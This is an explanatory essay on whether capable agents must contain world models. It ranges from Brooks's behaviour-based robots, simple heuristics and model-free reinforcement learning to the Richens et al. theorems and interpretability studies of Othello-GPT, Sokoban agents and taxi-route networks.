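Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers of control. The lowest treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, so that an obstacle one metre away pushed four times as hard as an obstacle two metres away. Allen added up these forces and moved in the direction of the total. The next layer picked a new random direction every ten seconds or so, and the top layer looked for distant places and steered Allen towards them. The lowest layer was always running, so Allen could still dodge people while it crossed a room.

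A later robot, Herbert, wandered around offices taking empty soda cans from people's desks. A laser system looked for shapes like a can and drove the robot until its arm was lined up with one. The arm's own behaviours monitored the wheels and began to search when the wheels stopped turning, without any message from the laser system. Once sensors on the arm had located the can, the arm moved the hand so that its fingers were on either side. The can then broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close, and the arm drew back.

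At each step, Herbert reacted to what its sensors were picking up, without predicting what would happen next. If someone put a can in its hand, it took the can as if it had found it itself. But a reaction can start for the wrong reason. If the wheels stopped because somebody was standing in a doorway, the arm would presumably start searching for a can that wasn't there. In practice Herbert was unreliable, and Brooks listed getting more than about a dozen behaviours to work well together among the problems still to be solved.

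Brooks also argued from evolution. Life took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, but people invented writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once an animal can do both. The same dates also fit the opposite view, that progress sped up because symbols are so powerful. Brooks considered this objection and answered that robots built around symbols performed worse than his. That was a fair point about the robots of 1990, but it is little evidence about later ones.

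At least one of Brooks's own robots used a model. Toto built a map as it explored, assigning a small group of processes to each landmark and linking the groups for neighbouring landmarks. When someone sent it to a place, a signal spread from the goal through these links and guided it there, so Toto had information about which landmark it would reach next. Brooks objected to the complete, central description that traditional designs relied on. *Intelligence Without Representation* has often been read as rejecting all representation, but in a later remark quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he called this criticism invalid and allowed "representations which are partial models of the world".

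### Catching a ball

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that a fielder can catch a high ball without predicting where it will land. The biologist Richard Dawkins had written that the fielder behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations, but players in experiments relied on simpler rules. In the simplest, which works if the ball is already high, the player fixes her gaze on the ball, starts running, and adjusts her speed to keep the angle of her gaze constant. Dogs catch Frisbees and dragonflies catch prey in much the same way.

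A little trigonometry explains why this works. If the ball is h metres above the player's eyes and d metres away along the ground, the angle θ of her gaze satisfies:

tan θ = h ÷ d

If a player runs so that her angle of gaze to the ball stays constant, her horizontal distance from the ball must shrink in proportion to its height above her eyes. At 45 degrees, a ball 20 metres above eye level is 20 metres away horizontally, and a ball 5 metres above eye level is 5 metres away. She is therefore at the ball when it comes down to eye level, and she doesn't need to know its speed, its spin or the wind direction to get there.

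The rule works less well early in the flight. Collins, in *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off*, points out that a player who followed it from the moment someone hit a ball straight up might first run away from the ball and then back towards it. The rule also does nothing except guide the fielder to the ball. A fielder who had only this rule couldn't tell a team-mate where to stand, or see that the ball was going over the fence and stop running. A prediction of where the ball will land would help with all of these.

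### Why a simpler rule can predict better

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue more broadly that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate as well as quicker. One of their examples is a rule called take-the-best. Suppose someone wants to know which of two cities has more people. She checks the clues one at a time, starting with the one that has most often been right when it distinguished two cities. If she finds that only one city has a football team in the top division, for instance, she picks that city and ignores the remaining clues.

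Gigerenzer's group compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every clue a weight. Across 20 data sets, regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best predicted new ones better. It used 2.4 clues on average, against 7.7 for regression. The result surprised the group, who had expected the simpler rule to be a little less accurate.

The explanation is that a prediction can go wrong in three ways:

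Total error = bias² + variance + noise

If we fit the same kind of rule to many samples of the same size, bias is the distance between the average of the fitted rules and the truth, and variance is how much the fitted rules differ from one another. Noise is the part of the data that nobody could predict. A flexible rule can match almost any pattern, so it tends to have low bias. But it also matches the chance patterns in its sample, which gives it high variance.

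Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this by fitting curves to 30 noisy temperature readings from an invented place. The true curve is a cubic, which a polynomial of degree 10 can match but a quadratic can't. But the quadratic predicts better on average, because the degree-10 polynomial fits the noise too. With more readings, the noise would tend to cancel out, and the degree-10 polynomial could predict better.

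These results show that a crude model can be more accurate than a detailed one when data are scarce. Some people take them to show that good decisions don't need models, but take-the-best is itself a way of making predictions. The results are a problem for O'Reilly's claim that greater intelligence comes from richer models, but not for the claim that it comes from more accurate ones. The best rule also varies with the environment. In one artificial environment, a more complicated version of take-the-best did better than the original, so an agent with several simple rules still needs some way to choose the right one.

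### The equal split

A stronger case against models comes from a rule that makes no predictions. An investor choosing among N assets can put 1/N of her money in each. The usual alternative, which the economist Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952, is to estimate each asset's average return and how the returns vary together, then calculate the mix with the best balance of return and risk. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 versions of this approach on seven datasets and found that none was consistently better than the equal split.

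*1/N* (2006), an earlier draft of the article, includes an example of what goes wrong. Two assets both have a true average return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best mix is half of each. Now suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead of 8%. Markowitz's method then gives:

Share in the first asset = (9 − 0.99 × 8) ÷ [(9 − 0.99 × 8) + (8 − 0.99 × 9)] = 1.08 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 635%

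The share in the second asset is −535%, which means she borrows and sells that much of it and puts the proceeds into the first. By her own figures, she should earn about 14% a year. She will actually average 8%, the same as with an equal split, but with a standard deviation of about 26% instead of 20%.

Like agent B in the parcel example, the investor makes perfect use of a false figure. But here her good planning makes the error more costly. If she had put everything into the first asset without borrowing, the same mistake would have cost her almost nothing. The equal split doesn't depend on any data, so it has no variance and avoids this kind of error, though it may be badly biased.

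DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that the basic version of Markowitz's method would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months with 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. Even so, DeMiguel and colleagues say they aren't recommending the equal split. They expect calculating the mix to do better when there is plenty of data, there are few assets, and the best mix is much better than an equal one.

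Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test with data up to 2023. Again no method won on every dataset, though more methods won on some datasets than in the original study. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, the return above a risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. On a set of US industry portfolios, Markowitz's basic method had a ratio of 0.55 when it could use the returns it was trying to predict, but only 0.06 when it had to rely on earlier returns. The equal split had a ratio of 0.22. An accurate model would therefore have helped investors a great deal, but they had no way to get one from ten years of data.

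### Learning what to do without learning what will happen

The equal split never learns. In model-free reinforcement learning, an agent does learn from experience, but only how good each action is in each situation, not what situation it leads to. A standard method is Q-learning, which the computer scientist Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and updates it after every step:

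New Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the max is the value of the best action a′ available there. The learning rate α controls how much each update changes the value, and γ controls how much weight later rewards get.

Suppose a courier takes the main road from the depot, arrives at a junction, and turns left to reach a shop. It gets a reward of 1 for the delivery and nothing before that. With α = 0.5, γ = 1 and all values starting at zero, repeating the trip gives:

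| After trip | Value of the main road, at the depot | Value of turning left, at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The reward gradually raises the value of the earlier choice too, and both values approach 1. The courier then has a good reason to take the main road but no record that the road leads to the junction.

Supporters of model-free learning argue that it is often all an agent needs. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that Q-learning finds the correct values in any environment with finitely many situations and actions, provided that what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. The agent must also keep trying every action in every situation, and the learning rate α must shrink at a suitable rate. Choosing the action with the highest value is then the best policy. The agent can also act quickly, since it doesn't search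 through possible futures, and it has no learned model whose errors a planner could magnify. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind reported that a neural network trained with Q-learning played 49 Atari games at a level comparable to a professional games tester, using only the screen and the score.

The method adapts poorly to change. If the left turn closes, a courier with a map can cross it off and plan another route. The Q-learning courier has to try the turn and fail, perhaps several times, before its values drop. Those values are predictions of a sort, but they only predict the reward for one goal. If its next job is to meet someone at the junction, it can't use them to work out how to get there.

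### Coelho Mollo's middle position

In *Intelligent Behaviour*, the philosopher Coelho Mollo (2022) argues that we should identify intelligence by behaviour and treat its causes as a separate question. He counts a system as intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, appropriate in many different circumstances, flexible when they change, suited to its goals, and informed by its past. He offers this as a working test rather than a strict definition, so he accepts that it may fail in far-fetched cases such as Block's lookup table.

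Herbert would probably fail the test, because it did only one job and didn't learn from experience. The Q-learning courier does learn, but it isn't general either. Coelho Mollo also excludes Deep Blue, though he calls its choice of moves rational in a narrow sense. He leaves it to experiments to determine whether bacteria or plants pass.

Many cognitive scientists explain intelligent behaviour by internal representations, which are states that guide a system's behaviour because they stand in for things outside the system. Coelho Mollo objects that the same scientists also use representations to explain rigid and unlearned behaviour, so having them can't be what makes a system intelligent. He suggests that the most general and flexible behaviour depends on being able to store representations, reuse them elsewhere and combine them in new ways, much as a speaker combines words into new sentences.

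He thinks less demanding forms of intelligence may need much less. An animal might find its way around with something like a map, and simpler structures may be enough for even less general behaviour. Even in people, part of the explanation for intelligent behaviour usually lies outside the head. Someone who writes a shopping list has less to remember, and what counts as flexible behaviour depends on what a body can do.

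Representations in this sense needn't be world models, so his argument doesn't settle whether intelligence requires one. It does suggest looking for one in agents that cope with many different tasks, for which the fielder's rule and the courier's values are not enough.

### Models that nobody built

The main reply to this view is that an agent may have a world model that nobody built into it. When the fielder is running in towards the ball, for example, she has to speed up if the angle of her gaze falls and slow down if it rises. This works only because of how running changes the angle, so one might say that her habit contains some information about the effects of her actions.

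Everything might then have a model, even a thermostat, the same worry that O'Reilly's bacteria raised. But an investigator could recover very few predictions from the fielder's habit, perhaps only that running faster towards the ball raises the angle. The wiring in Herbert would yield little more, and Herbert's programmer knew most clearly why the arm should start when the wheels stopped.

The reply is much stronger for a network that has learned to do many different things. Even if its designers rewarded it only for results, training could still have given it information about what each action leads to. Richens and colleagues prove that some agents must have learned such information.

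## Must a capable agent contain a world model?

The good regulator theorem was an early attempt to prove that a capable agent must contain a world model. Two researchers in cybernetics, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, published it in 1970 in an article titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps some outcome steady while conditions change, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby proved a much weaker claim than the one in their title.

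### The good regulator theorem

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, the regulator responds to the state of the system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose a regulator varies its response to the same state. If the responses lead to different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by sticking to one of them. If they lead to the same outcome, varying the response achieves nothing. So the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby counted this fixed rule as a model because it maps each state of the system to a state of the regulator.

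Such a rule can ignore the system completely. Suppose a valve controls the flow from a water main into a tank, and the aim is to keep the water level steady. A regulator that always keeps the valve shut succeeds perfectly, whatever the pressure in the main. Richens and colleagues object that a policy with the same action for every state would count as a model, though it contains no information about the system. The word "every" in the title is also too strong, because the theorem covers only regulators that aren't "unnecessarily complex", as *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out. A regulator that switched at random between two equally good responses would do just as well, but the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

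John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a repair in a 2021 post on LessWrong. In his version, the regulator gets evidence about the system and stores something in its memory before it finds out which task it has to do. If the possible tasks are varied enough, a regulator that always does as well as the evidence allows must have stored the probability of each state of the system.

For example, suppose someone reads a barometer in the morning and leaves a note for a colleague, who has to decide in the afternoon whether to hang out washing or paint a fence. Hanging out washing is worth the risk if the chance of rain is below 50%, and painting is if it is below 20%. A note that reads "probably dry" is enough for the washing but not for the fence. If the colleague might face a job with any break-even point, the note has to give the probability itself. Such a note is a model in a more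 serious sense than a shut valve is, but it describes the system's state and not how the regulator's actions would change it.

Control theory has a related result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published in 1976. Roughly, if a linear controller completely cancels a lasting disturbance, and still does so when the machine's properties change slightly, it must contain a part that can generate the same pattern as the disturbance. Suppose a cruise control adds 2 units of throttle for each mile per hour that the car is below its target speed, and a long hill requires 10 extra units. The car settles 5 miles per hour below the target, because the controller would add nothing at the target speed. The usual fix is to make the throttle depend on the running total of the error. When the error reaches zero, the total stops changing and the extra 10 units stay on,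 so a constant push cancels the hill's constant pull. The controller would need a part that oscillates at the same rate to cancel a disturbance that rises and falls regularly. The result covers a narrow class of systems, and it requires the controller to contain only the pattern of the disturbance, which is much less than a model of what each action would do.

### Models that an observer attributes

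Virgo and colleagues prove a good regulator theorem that applies to a much wider range of agents, including animals that regulate their own bodies. They call an agent a good regulator if the agent and its environment, once in a certain set of acceptable joint states, never leave that set. An observer can then treat each internal state of the agent as a belief about which states the environment might be in. These beliefs change with each sensor reading in a way that fits how the environment behaves.

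Suppose, for example, that a thermostat is meant to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 20 degrees and off at 24. Once this cycle starts, the thermostat is in its "on" state only between 20 and 23 degrees, and in its "off" state only between 21 and 24. So an observer can interpret the "on" state as a belief that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees.

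The shut valve has a model too, but a trivial one. The regulator that keeps it shut needs only one internal state, so it has only one belief, that the pressure could be anything. Virgo and colleagues give the same explanation for the many simple machines that do a task with no apparent model. They accept that the model depends partly on the observer, who decides what counts as success and which set of joint states to use. An observer who chose differently might attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat.

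This keeps the claim in Conant and Ashby's title true but makes it nearly trivial. If every successful regulator has a model, having one can't explain why some agents are more intelligent than others. To explain that, we would need a proof that better performance requires a more accurate model.

### Goals of increasing depth

Richens and colleagues give such a proof for agents that can pursue many goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent always sees the current one. Each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each state, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions and never chooses among them at random.

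A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, each either immediately, at the next step, or at any later time. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or alert an engineer to the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest alternative. If the repair has 12 sub-goals and alerting an engineer has one, the depth is 12.

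The agent's failure rate, δ, is a limit on its regret. On every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. For B and C from the parcel example to meet this condition, δ would have to be at least 0.29. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof is a procedure for extracting a model from the agent's choices. Suppose an investigator wants to use a courier's choices to find out how often route 1 succeeds. The courier's goal is to try the route ten times, but it must first signal a forecast. If it sounds its horn, it achieves the goal only if at most k of the ten trips succeed, and if it flashes its lights, only if more than k succeed. The courier can't influence how many trips succeed, so it can affect its chance of achieving the goal only through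 its choice of signal.

The investigator poses this goal with k = 0, then 1, then 2 and so on, and notes where the courier's signal changes. If route 1 really succeeds with probability 0.7, the choices near the change look like this:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Perfect courier | Courier with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Lights | Lights |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Lights | Either |
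| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Horn | Either |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Horn | Horn |

A perfect courier first sounds its horn at k = 7, the median number of successes, so the investigator divides 7 by 10 and gets 0.7. A courier with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely forecast if it is at least half as likely as the other. Its first horn could therefore come at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. The investigator needs only the opening signals, so the courier doesn't have to make the trips. By repeating this for every state, action and result, the investigator can build a model of the whole environment.

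The procedure can also help diagnose a bad agent. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts well by the standard of its own model, the investigator recovers that model, even if it is false. Agent B from the parcel example, which estimated route 1's chance of success at 0.4, would first sound its horn at k = 4. Since the true chance of at most four successes is about 5%, B would do very badly, but the investigator would have found its mistake. Agent C is harder to diagnose because its choices don't follow from its estimates and so may not reveal them.

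### How accurate the model must be

Richens and colleagues prove that the investigator's estimate of any transition probability P satisfies:

|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ [(n − 1)(1 − δ)])

The limit gets tighter as the agent achieves deeper goals or fails less often. Ten trips need a goal of depth 21, because each trip adds two sub-goals (setting off and getting the required result) and the opening signal adds one. The table gives the limit for P = 0.5 and the largest error an agent's choices could actually produce, which is calculated from the probability of each number of successes.

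| Depth n | Attempts | δ | Limit from the formula | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 201 | 100 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The formula is loose because its proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and spread. For deep goals and small failure rates, Richens and colleagues derive a sharper result, in which the error shrinks like δ/√n + 1/n. The two results are consistent because the formula gives only an upper bound on the error. That bound shrinks like 1/√n even when δ is zero, but the true error can shrink faster.

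When δ is zero, the agent must switch at the median, which is always within one success of the average. Dividing the median by the number of attempts, n, leaves an error of at most 1/n. When δ is above zero, the agent can switch anywhere in a band around the median. The band widens with the spread in the number of successes, which is proportional to √n, so its width as a fraction of the attempts shrinks like 1/√n.

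Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it handles deep enough goals. With δ = 0.99, the agent needs only 1% of the best possible chance of success, but at a depth of 5,001 the formula still limits the error in its estimate of P to 0.1 when P = 0.5. Over 2,500 attempts, the share of successes will almost certainly be close to half, so an agent whose estimate was far off would sometimes choose a forecast with practically no chance of coming true.

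Rare events are an exception. Suppose a lift gets stuck on 1% of trips. The chance that it never gets stuck in 50 trips is about 61%, so even a perfect agent would bet on no failures, and the investigator would estimate the probability of getting stuck as zero. Success at goals of depth 101 therefore doesn't require the agent to know that the lift ever gets stuck, a fact that could matter a great deal to passengers.

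### Agents that can do without one

At n = 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no limit. Richens and colleagues prove that no method could give one for an agent that only has to reach its goal at the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. A courier that always prefers route 1 to route 2 might do so because the routes' chances of success are 0.7 and 0.5, or 0.02 and 0.01.

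The theorem also doesn't cover the fielder from the last section, for a different reason. Catching a ball takes many steps, but it is a single goal, and a rule for achieving one goal needn't contain much information about the environment. The same is true of the Q-learning courier. However, an agent that could achieve all the goals in the proof would have an implicit world model, even if its training was model-free.

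Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent trained to succeed at a wide range of long tasks must learn a world model. Leaving the model out of the design therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning one. It also follows that if an environment is too complicated or unpredictable to model, no agent can be reliably good at long tasks in it from the start.

### A test with 20 states

To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. Their questions were simpler than the courier's. An agent had to bet either that a result would occur several times in a row or that it would fail to occur several times in a row.

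| Steps of experience | Mean error, depth 10 | Mean error, depth 50 | Mean error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper questions reduced the error at first and then made little difference, probably because the remaining error was in the agent's own estimates. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03, which is close to the error that remained.

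Every agent failed completely at some of its goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from agents whose average regret was low. The models' error also fell roughly as 1/√n, as the theorem would suggest, where n was now the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average regret to 4%.

However, these agents all planned with explicit world models. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can find an existing model from an agent's choices alone, but not that training an agent without a model would give it one. To test that, researchers have to examine networks that nobody equipped with a model.

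### Changing environments

So far the goals have varied while the environment has stayed the same. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Tom Everitt varied the environment and proved that an agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes must have learned what causes what in its environment.

Richens and colleagues point out that this takes more knowledge than achieving many goals in a fixed environment. Suppose a car's warning light comes on whenever the engine overheats. To reach its goals in this car, a robot driver needs to know how often each action leads to a hot engine and a lit warning light. It doesn't need to know which causes the other, because the two always occur together. If a mechanic disconnects the light, the robot does need to know, or it might take the unlit light as a sign that the engine is cool.

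Even a perfect agent may lack some causal knowledge. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves this with a pair of environments, which can be pictured as two cities. In each city, a courier makes one trip a day by one of two routes, and a coin toss each morning decides which routes are open. In the first city, either both are open or both are closed. In the second, exactly one is open. Either route has a 0.5 chance of being open in either city, so the courier can achieve every goal equally well without knowing which city it is in. But after a failure on route 1, only a courier that knew it was in the second city could tell that route 2 would have worked.

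### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. A courier that tossed a coin to choose between its horn and its lights would forecast correctly half the time. That is always at least half as good as the best possible, but its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. A courier that meets this condition can still randomise, but it must favour the better forecast when one is much more likely than the other. The investigator then looks for the value of k at which the courier's preference changes. The resulting estimate is less certain. With P = 0.5, 50 attempts and δ = 0.25, the limit on the error is about 0.14, compared with 0.08 for an agent that never randomises.

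Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can't always see what state they are in, which is more surprising. None of the goals has a deadline, so a courier that can't see anything could move at random until it has happened to try route 1 ten times, and it might achieve the goal without ever knowing it. It needs knowledge only to choose its opening signal, which reveals what it knows about the route, as before.

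This works only because the goals refer to the true state of the environment. If every state looked the same to the agent and the goals referred only to what it saw, the best policy wouldn't depend on the probabilities, and no investigator could recover them. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slowness counted against the agent, as it does in most real tasks. The extension is mathematically sound but therefore has little bearing on how real agents cope with hidden information.

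A third improvement makes the original result more convincing. Few real tasks resemble a forecast that at most five of ten trips will succeed, which covers 638 sequences of success and failure. Cifuentes proves that goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as succeeding three times in a row or failing on the first try. If P is 0.7, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.343, which is better than the 0.3 chance of failing on the first try, but the chance of four in a row is only 0.240. A perfect courier will therefore bet on three successes but not on four. The first choice shows that P is at least 0.682, and the second that it is at most 0.725.

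### Good results on average

In the original theorem, complete failure at one of the test goals is enough to remove the guarantee. Nayebi assumes only that the agent's average regret is low. The argument rests on a formula for the regret of an agent that has to bet for or against an outcome:

Regret = (probability of betting the wrong way) × 4m ÷ (1 + 2m)

Here m is the distance between the outcome's true probability and 0.5. An agent with a regret of 0.1 bets the wrong way about 11% of the time if the probability is 0.9, and 55% of the time if it is 0.55. So an agent with low average regret must get most of the clear cases right, but it can still get many of the close ones wrong.

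Nayebi's limit on the average error of the recovered model has a part that doesn't shrink as goals get deeper. With an average regret of 5%, the limit always stays above 0.05. This is to be expected, because the agent might know nineteen transitions in twenty perfectly and be completely wrong about the twentieth. Such an agent could still have a low average regret, but it would fail a requirement to do well on every goal.

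Nayebi asks what agents that see only part of their environment can predict about their future observations. A simple bet for or against an observation doesn't reveal the probability an agent gives it. Suppose a lamp behind a closed door is either green or red, and never changes. An agent should bet on green whether the chance of green is 0.6 or 0.9. To find the agent's probability, the investigator can offer it choices between betting on green and entering lotteries with known chances of winning. If the agent prefers green to lotteries with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 85%, but not to one with a chance of 95%, it puts the probability of green at about 0.9. The lotteries serve the same purpose as the washing and the fence in Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem.

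Nayebi also proves that some agents need memory. Suppose two junctions look identical, but the bridge ahead is open with probability 0.9 at the northern junction and 0.1 at the southern one. A courier that can't remember how it got there must bet the same way at both. If it always bets that the bridge is open, its regret is 0 at the northern junction and 1 − 0.1/0.9, or 0.89, at the southern one, which averages 0.44 if it visits them equally often. To do much better, it has to remember enough to tell the junctions apart. It wouldn't need that memory if its tasks never involved the bridge. Nayebi stresses that an agent need only make the distinctions that its tasks test, so what its model must cover depends on how varied those tasks are.

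### What the proofs leave open

Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The courier must already have this information, because it has to choose its signal before it tries the route. We can also find an object's weight with scales, by balancing it against known weights, but the object is on the scales at the time, and we wouldn't say they have a model of it. One might still doubt that the courier has a model, because its information could be spread over thousands of separate responses, as in Block's lookup table, and it might have no way of combining them to solve a new kind of problem.

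The theorem also leaves out agents that learn on the job, because it requires the agent to commit itself in advance. Someone who arrives in a strange town may need only a few trips to learn which route is better. But on the first day she would do badly on the courier's goals, because she would have to choose her forecasts before making any trips. By Chollet's definition, she could still be highly intelligent, because she can build a model of the town quickly even though she doesn't have one yet.

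The procedure also depends on returning to the same state many times. A goal of depth 101 requires 50 visits, but a real driver never faces exactly the same traffic twice. One could treat similar situations as the same state, but the theorem doesn't cover the errors this would introduce, and it assumes that the probabilities never change.

Finally, the proofs don't show that an agent with a good model is capable, since it may still plan badly, as agent C does. They also don't show that the more capable of two agents has the more accurate model. Suppose one agent never fails at goals of depth 51 or less, and another, with a worse planner, is that reliable only up to depth 11. When P is 0.5, the formula limits the error in the first agent's model to 0.1 and in the second's to 0.22, but the second model could still be exact. The theorems support the claim that good models are necessary for success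 at a wide range of tasks, but experiments are needed to find out whether more capable agents tend to have more accurate models.

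## Do more capable AI systems have better world models?

Researchers have used two tests to look for world models in networks that weren't built with one. In the first, they look inside the network for information about the state of the world, change it, and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match. In the second, they check whether all the network's outputs could come from a single consistent world, without looking inside the network, and a network that passes the first test can still fail this one.

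### A board inside a network

The best-known search for a world model inside a network used Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It saw only the list of squares played, not the colours, the rules or the shape of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93%. A copy trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well on games it had never seen, so it hadn't simply memorised the games.

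To test whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small second network that predicts the state of the board from the first one's internal activity. At its best, the probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

But a network might contain information that it never uses. So Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe's output indicated that one square had changed, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had no effect. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The second result is more impressive, because the network can't have learned a separate response to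 boards that never occur.

A simpler, linear probe got at least 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that such results depend on how the probe has to label the board, for instance by each disc's colour or relative to whose turn it is. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board.

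Othello-GPT contains information about what each move leads to, as well as the current position. If an investigator adds a move to the list of moves it is given, the board inside the network changes accordingly. However, nobody trained it to win, so we can't use it to tell whether a better world model makes a better player.

### Plans inside a model-free player

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that does have a goal. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network is model-free, like the Q-learning courier.

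Bush and colleagues guessed that a planner would need two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Very simple probes predicted both far more accurately from the network than from the puzzle. When drawn as arrows on the grid, these predictions usually formed paths from the boxes to the targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

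Bush and colleagues then changed the plans in 200 puzzles designed so that the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. The player normally took the short path. They altered the network's activity so that the squares on the short path were marked "never" and the start of the long path was marked with an arrow. The player then took the long path and still solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. Random changes of the same size had this effect in about 30% of cases. Changing the planned route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases.

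The study also gives some evidence on whether capability and internal models improve together. When the player had to wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate and it solved more puzzles. Bush and colleagues tested copies of the network saved during training and found that those whose plans the probes could read more accurately gained more from the wait. This is only a correlation, and the probes partly predict the player's own habits, which may become more regular with practice. The experiments that changed the player's plans are better evidence that the network uses what the probes found.

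Bush and colleagues mention that networks of this type have outperformed MuZero, which plans with an explicit learned model, at Sokoban. So an agent without a separate model can plan better than an agent with one. It is still unknown whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in messier environments.

### Good directions from a bad map

Predicting legal moves can be a very weak test of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

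Vafa and colleagues suggest two stricter tests. A network should allow the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same state, and different continuations after two that lead to different states. They applied these tests to networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from it 91% of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead, the network allowed the same continuations only about 10% of the time.

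The difference matters when the network has to take a detour. Vafa and colleagues created detours by sometimes replacing the network's next turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The destination was always still reachable. The table gives the share of trips that ended in a valid route.

| Training routes | Same state treated alike | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
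| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied traffic | 5% | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn means that roughly a third of trips include at least one. The first network's success rate also fell by about a third, which suggests that a single detour usually made it fail.

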